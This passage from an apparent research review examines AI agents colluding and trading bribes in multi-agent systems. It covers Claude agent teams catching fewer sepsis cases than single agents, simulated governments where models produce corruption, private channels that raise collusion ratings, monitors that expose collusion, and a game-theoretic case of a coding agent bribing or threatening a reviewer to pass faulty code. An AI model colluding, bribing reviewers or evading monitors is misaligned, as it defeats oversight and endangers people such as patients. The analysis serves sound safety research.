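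Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, got the same result as Schikora in China and Germany, which makes Schikora's finding more credible. Groups were more corrupt than individuals both when offering bribes and when taking them. German women were the only exception, which may be chance, as results for subgroups often are. The replication data, which Li, Bühren and Frank (2015) published as *Converted data*, cover 504 students from the universities of Kassel and Nankai.

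A second reviewer is therefore most useful to an operator if it can't talk to the first. But separating them may not be enough if both run on the same model. Some of the models Zeng and Rudzicz tested gave the same answer to an offer every time. If two copies react identically, the chance that both take the bribe is $q$, not $q^2$, so the second copy adds no protection.

### Naming who is responsible

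A team of AI agents can also fail because each agent leaves a problem to the others. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied this with software that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that catches at least 95% of cases and keeps the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. These goals conflict, because treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 to meet the 95% target. Even if it treated no one else, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient.

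In some runs a single agent built the program, and in others a manager divided the work among eight coding agents. With Mythos Preview, the strongest Claude model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with two less capable models.

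Srinivasan and colleagues then tried various changes to the teams:

- Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.
- Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap, and neither did requiring agents to refer safety concerns to the manager.
- Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped with three of the five models but gave uneven results with the other two.
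- Naming a lead and also having the manager write a safety document brought the teams back to the single agent's level with every model.

The lead seems to have worked because an agent tested the finished program. An AI system read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed the danger to patients and tried to fix it. These three behaviours accounted for 76% of the lead's benefit but only 6% of the document's. The document seems to have only made agents more cautious. The 76% may be too high because the AI system knew how each run had ended, which could have influenced what it counted as noticing a danger, although it had to support each label with a quotation.

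The results were similar but weaker for a program that recommends news articles, where teams let through more misinformation than single agents. Naming a lead and adding a document closed most of the gap, except with Opus 4.6, where the team remained 8 points behind the single agent. In another experiment, agents wrote consulting proposals, and Opus 4.1 teams with an independent ethics lead wrote more ethical ones than the single agent did. All the agents were Claude models, so other companies' models may respond differently.

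Nobody offered the agents anything in these experiments, so we don't know whether a safety lead would refuse a bribe. The lead would be an obvious target for a coding agent trying to get a faulty program approved, and if the lead could overrule everyone, the agent wouldn't need to persuade a second reviewer. But a lead that tests the finished program could catch a fault that a bribed reviewer had passed, unless the agent had bribed the lead too.

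### Simulated governments

How authority is divided could also matter in larger groups. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026) simulated governments in which 21 to 28 AI agents played institutions such as a treasury, a parliament and a supreme court. They compared three invented systems that aren't meant to represent real countries. The "communist" system concentrates power in the executive, the "socialist" one has an elected parliament and a planned mixed economy, and the "federal" one separates the executive, legislature and courts.

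Another language model searched the transcripts for corruption. Each cell gives the share of runs in which the model found at least one clear case of a core offence, such as bribery, extortion, theft or favouritism. Most cells cover ten runs.

| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 30% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 70% | 50% | 60% |
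| Qwen3.5-2B | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 80% | 100% |

Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that the system of government matters more than the model, except where a model is corrupt in every run. The table doesn't support this very well. Averaged over the three systems, the rate ranges from 23% for Claude to 100% for Qwen3.5-4B. Averaged over the six models, it ranges only from 57% in the socialist system to 74% in the communist one. The system matters more only if we look at GPT-5 Mini and Claude alone, and the communist system is worse for one of them while the federal system is worse for the other.

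The systems also differ in many ways at once, including the number of agents, their roles and the economy, so comparing them can't show whether any one feature, such as an independent court, reduces corruption. When Vedanta and Kumaraguru removed the political labels for GPT-5 Mini, they saw broadly the same pattern of failures, so the labels alone don't explain it.

It is also doubtful how much of this corruption the agents themselves committed. The agents write short descriptions of what happens, and the example of bribery involves fuel smugglers bribing transport officers who aren't agents in the simulation. A model that writes a plot about corrupt officials wouldn't necessarily take a bribe itself. People who checked 200 passages mostly agreed with the model that searched the transcripts, but they judged whether the passage contained corruption, not who had committed it.

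The comparisons most useful to an operator are missing from Vedanta and Kumaraguru's results. They planned to block private messages, block transfers of money, and add a charter reading "No bribes. Disclose conflicts. Cite rules. No collusion." They also planned to remove two sets of prompts that make the simulation reason step by step. They mark all of these tests as not run. Elsewhere they list similar settings as executed and write that light safeguards reduce the risk in some conditions, but they give no figures. So we can't tell from their work whether a written ban or a block on transfers reduces bribery.

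### Giving two agents a private channel

In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested one of these factors. Their agents work together on problems such as dividing up tasks in a software team, and normally talk on a public channel. In one experiment, the researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel without suggesting any use for it.

The researchers had a language model rate the pair's messages for collusion from 0 to 5. To measure the pair's advantage, they calculated how much each agent lost by not making the best choice available to it, then subtracted the pair's average loss from the other agents' average loss.

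Across 19 models, the private channel raised the collusion rating by 0.51 points (95% interval 0.35 to 0.71). The pair's advantage rose by 0.31 points (interval −0.52 to 1.19), which could easily be chance. So the agents talked more like colluders without reliably gaining from it. Some of this talk may have been ordinary teamwork, since one agent used the channel to tell its partner which task it was taking and suggest they avoid duplicates.

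The pair did gain significantly with GPT-4.1 Mini in a longer test of 50 paired runs. But Nakamura and colleagues chose this model because it had shown a large gain in the first ten runs, and they added to those runs instead of starting again, so the measured effect is probably larger than the real one.

In Seyedin and colleagues' game without a manager, agents contributed something in an average of 59% of turns when they couldn't talk, 70% when they could only talk privately and 92% when they could only talk publicly. Adding private messages to public ones left the average at 92%. But Gemini contributed less often with private messages (32% of turns) than with no messages (56%).

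Private channels seem more dangerous when agents already aim to collude. Nakamura and colleagues told pairs of GPT-5.4 Mini agents to maximise their joint reward, and in half of the runs another copy of the model monitored their private messages. When it found the pair dividing tasks, it posted a report on the public channel. With monitoring, the pair's average advantage fell from 3.8 points to 0.4 over 40 matched runs.

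This seems to conflict with Baltaji and Varshney's result that disclosure made bribery more common. But their record showed agents that paying the leader had worked, while Nakamura and colleagues' monitor exposed a plan before the agents had chosen their tasks, so the other agents could respond by taking the tasks that the pair wanted. An operator that finds a side offer in a private message might do better to announce it immediately than to publish a history of successful offers.

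No agent paid another in these experiments. The closest thing to a side offer was a tactic in which colluding agents presented a request as a favour to the other agent, then asked for something in return. In the software team, this made the colluders better off in only three of nine comparisons between models and networks. In the researchers' example, an agent offers nothing of value and only tells a colleague that a longer task would suit its schedule.

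### Rewarding the agent that reports an offer

An operator can also ask the agents themselves to report bribes. This affects the briber's decision even if most recipients say nothing. Suppose that a recipient reports an offer with probability $r$ and that the briber then loses $F$ points. Making the offer pays only if

$$qv > c + rF$$

In the code-review example, the coding agent gains 20 points from a pass, loses 5 by giving the help, and is fined 30 if reported. If half of all reviewers would comply, the agent loses points on average by making the offer when more than one reviewer in six reports it.

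Leniency, meaning a reduced penalty for someone who reports their own offence, should make reports more likely. Dušek and colleagues describe a cartel game in which prices fell when members who reported the cartel escaped their fines. Cartel members are equals, but a bribe has a giver and a taker, so it matters which of them gets leniency.

In the code-review example, a reviewer that already has its tests does 4 points better by keeping them and rejecting the code than by approving it. But if the coding agent can report the bribe without being fined, it can threaten to expose a reviewer that doesn't approve the code. With a fine of 30 points, the reviewer would approve it if it thought the coding agent was more than about 13% likely to carry out the threat. Leniency for the briber can therefore make the recipient more likely to return the favour. Leniency for a recipient that reports before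 doing the favour doesn't have this problem.

Whether AI agents report misconduct seems to depend on the situation. Wang's audit agents usually told a senior colleague about the client's job hint, and 24 of the 38 mathematics agents that knew about the cheating protested or reported it. None of the agents attacking Hugging Face alerted a human. In Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis task, a duty to refer safety concerns to the manager didn't solve the problem.

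One reason for the difference may be that team members can report only the faults they notice, and few of them tested the whole program. A bribe, much like the client's job hint, arrives as a message to the agent that has to decide, so a duty to report offers might work better than a duty to report faults, at least when the offer is recognisable as a bribe. An experimenter could test this by giving a reviewer a simple way to report the coding agent's offer of help, and varying whether the reviewer may keep the help, must give it back or gets a reward.

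So far, the strongest tests of pay and joint decisions against real bribes have involved people. Seyedin and colleagues' AI managers and voters made side deals, but the rules allowed them. Tests of the safety lead, the safety document and peer review involved conflicting goals but no offer, and the monitor of private messages was tested on agents told to favour themselves. The simulated governments produced stories about bribery, but without a controlled offer. Among the reporting rules, only the deposit system was tested with an actual side offer, in a very small demonstration with robots.
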